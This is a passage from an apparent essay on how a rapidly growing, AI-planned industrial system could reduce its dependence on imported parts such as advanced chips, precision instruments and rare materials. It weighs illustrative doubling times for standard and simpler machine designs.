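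The imports wouldn't all be equally scarce. If the imported 2% consisted of 1.9% bolts and 0.1% chips, and outsiders had plenty of bolts, only the chips would limit production. The planner could therefore ignore most of its imports and work on the one or two that were scarce.

Outside supply would also grow. If it rose by 30% a year, the rate at which ASML plans to expand its production of EUV machines in 2027, a system that doubled every year would have to cut its imports per unit of output by 35% a year. After ten years, each unit of output could use only about 1.3% of the imports it used at the start.

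Redesign can reduce the number of scarce parts each machine needs, but probably only up to a point. Suppose a robot contains 64 chips of a scarce type. Engineers could combine their functions, as Tesla did with some of its chips, until one chip was enough, which would halve the number six times. If each chip could then control 16 robots, that would add four more halvings, and the same supply of chips would be enough for about a thousand times as many robots. After that, the planner would probably have to eliminate the chip or make it.

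This example is optimistic because it counts chips rather than the work they do. A chip that replaced 64 others would probably be larger and more advanced, so it might use more of the scarce factory capacity than the example implies. Ten halvings in ten years would also require the planner to pass the one-year test ten times in a row, and hardly any redesign by human engineers has passed it once.

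But the system might not need ten doublings, because the imports have to last only until it is big enough to make them itself. If it started with 1% of the world's industry, seven doublings would make it larger than all of today's industry.

### Which imports would come last

Both the NASA study and Sells's thesis list electronics among the hardest parts to make. How hard the other listed parts are to make depends more on the system. A printer that makes plastic parts can't make its own motors, but a factory with steel and aluminium wire could make them early on. Ball bearings need good steel and accurate grinding machines, but plain bearings can replace them in many places.

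Advanced chips would probably come last. Making them would require equivalents of ASML and its many suppliers, very pure chemicals, and the rest of a chip factory. Each of these would add new parts to the list, so m could easily stay above 1 for a long time. The system could make simpler chips much sooner, and these might be good enough to run motors. It would then need advanced chips mainly for the AI itself. If the amount of planning grew more slowly than the output of steel and machinery, demand for advanced chips would too.

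The system could also provide cheap buildings or electricity to chipmakers that lacked them, in exchange for chips. The chipmakers would still have to wait for lithography machines.

An industrial system may also have to import the instruments that keep its machines accurate. If every copy of a machine were slightly less accurate than its parent, the errors would build up. RepRap's designers added adjusting screws so that a builder can make the copy as accurate as the original, but the builder needs measuring instruments such as digital callipers, which the printer can't make. Precision instruments are also among the vitamin parts in the NASA study. They should be easier to manage than chips, though, because one instrument can check thousands of machines.

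### What simpler machines would cost

A system that uses only what it can make will often have worse machines. Its motors may be heavier because they contain no rare earths, and its cutting tools may wear out faster without tungsten. If these machines produced two thirds as much for the same investment, the system would take 18 months to double in size instead of 12.

Suppose a planner can choose between two designs for the system in the import example (the numbers are again illustrative). The standard design doubles every 12 months and imports 2% of its inputs, while the simpler one doubles every 18 months and imports 0.2%.

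| Plan | Time to reach 50,000 units a year | Time to reach 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design only | 5.6 years | never |
| Simpler design only | 8.5 years | 13.4 years |
| Standard design, then the simpler one | 5.6 years | 10.6 years |

Switching is nearly three years faster than using the simpler design from the start. So a planner in a hurry should import freely while outsiders have parts to spare and aim for higher closure only as those parts run short. This would work only if the planner had tested the simpler machines and built their tooling before reaching the limit. The table also leaves out the time lost converting existing factories, which is unlikely to be zero.

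However, simpler machines can sometimes speed up growth. Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and most of a panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors. In theory, a much lighter plant designed to last one year could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 km of power lines. To double a stock of machines that last only a year, an industrial system must make twice as many as it would if they never wore out, so a short life is worthwhile if it more than halves the resources needed to make each machine. The lighter panels would easily meet that condition for energy.

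They would also create new shortages. The design uses perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that nobody yet makes on this scale. At about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use, it would need more caesium and iodine than today's known reserves contain. Iodine could come from seawater, but the planner would probably need a version without caesium after two or three doublings.

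Building a whole system from new designs would also mean testing many unfamiliar machines at once. The planner could avoid some of this testing by using older technology, such as induction motors, plain bearings and aluminium cables, which engineers have studied for decades and which is made mostly from common materials. But using the same few parts everywhere is also risky. If the standard bearing had a fault that developed slowly, like the one in Takata's propellant, it would eventually affect almost every machine, including those that make new bearings.
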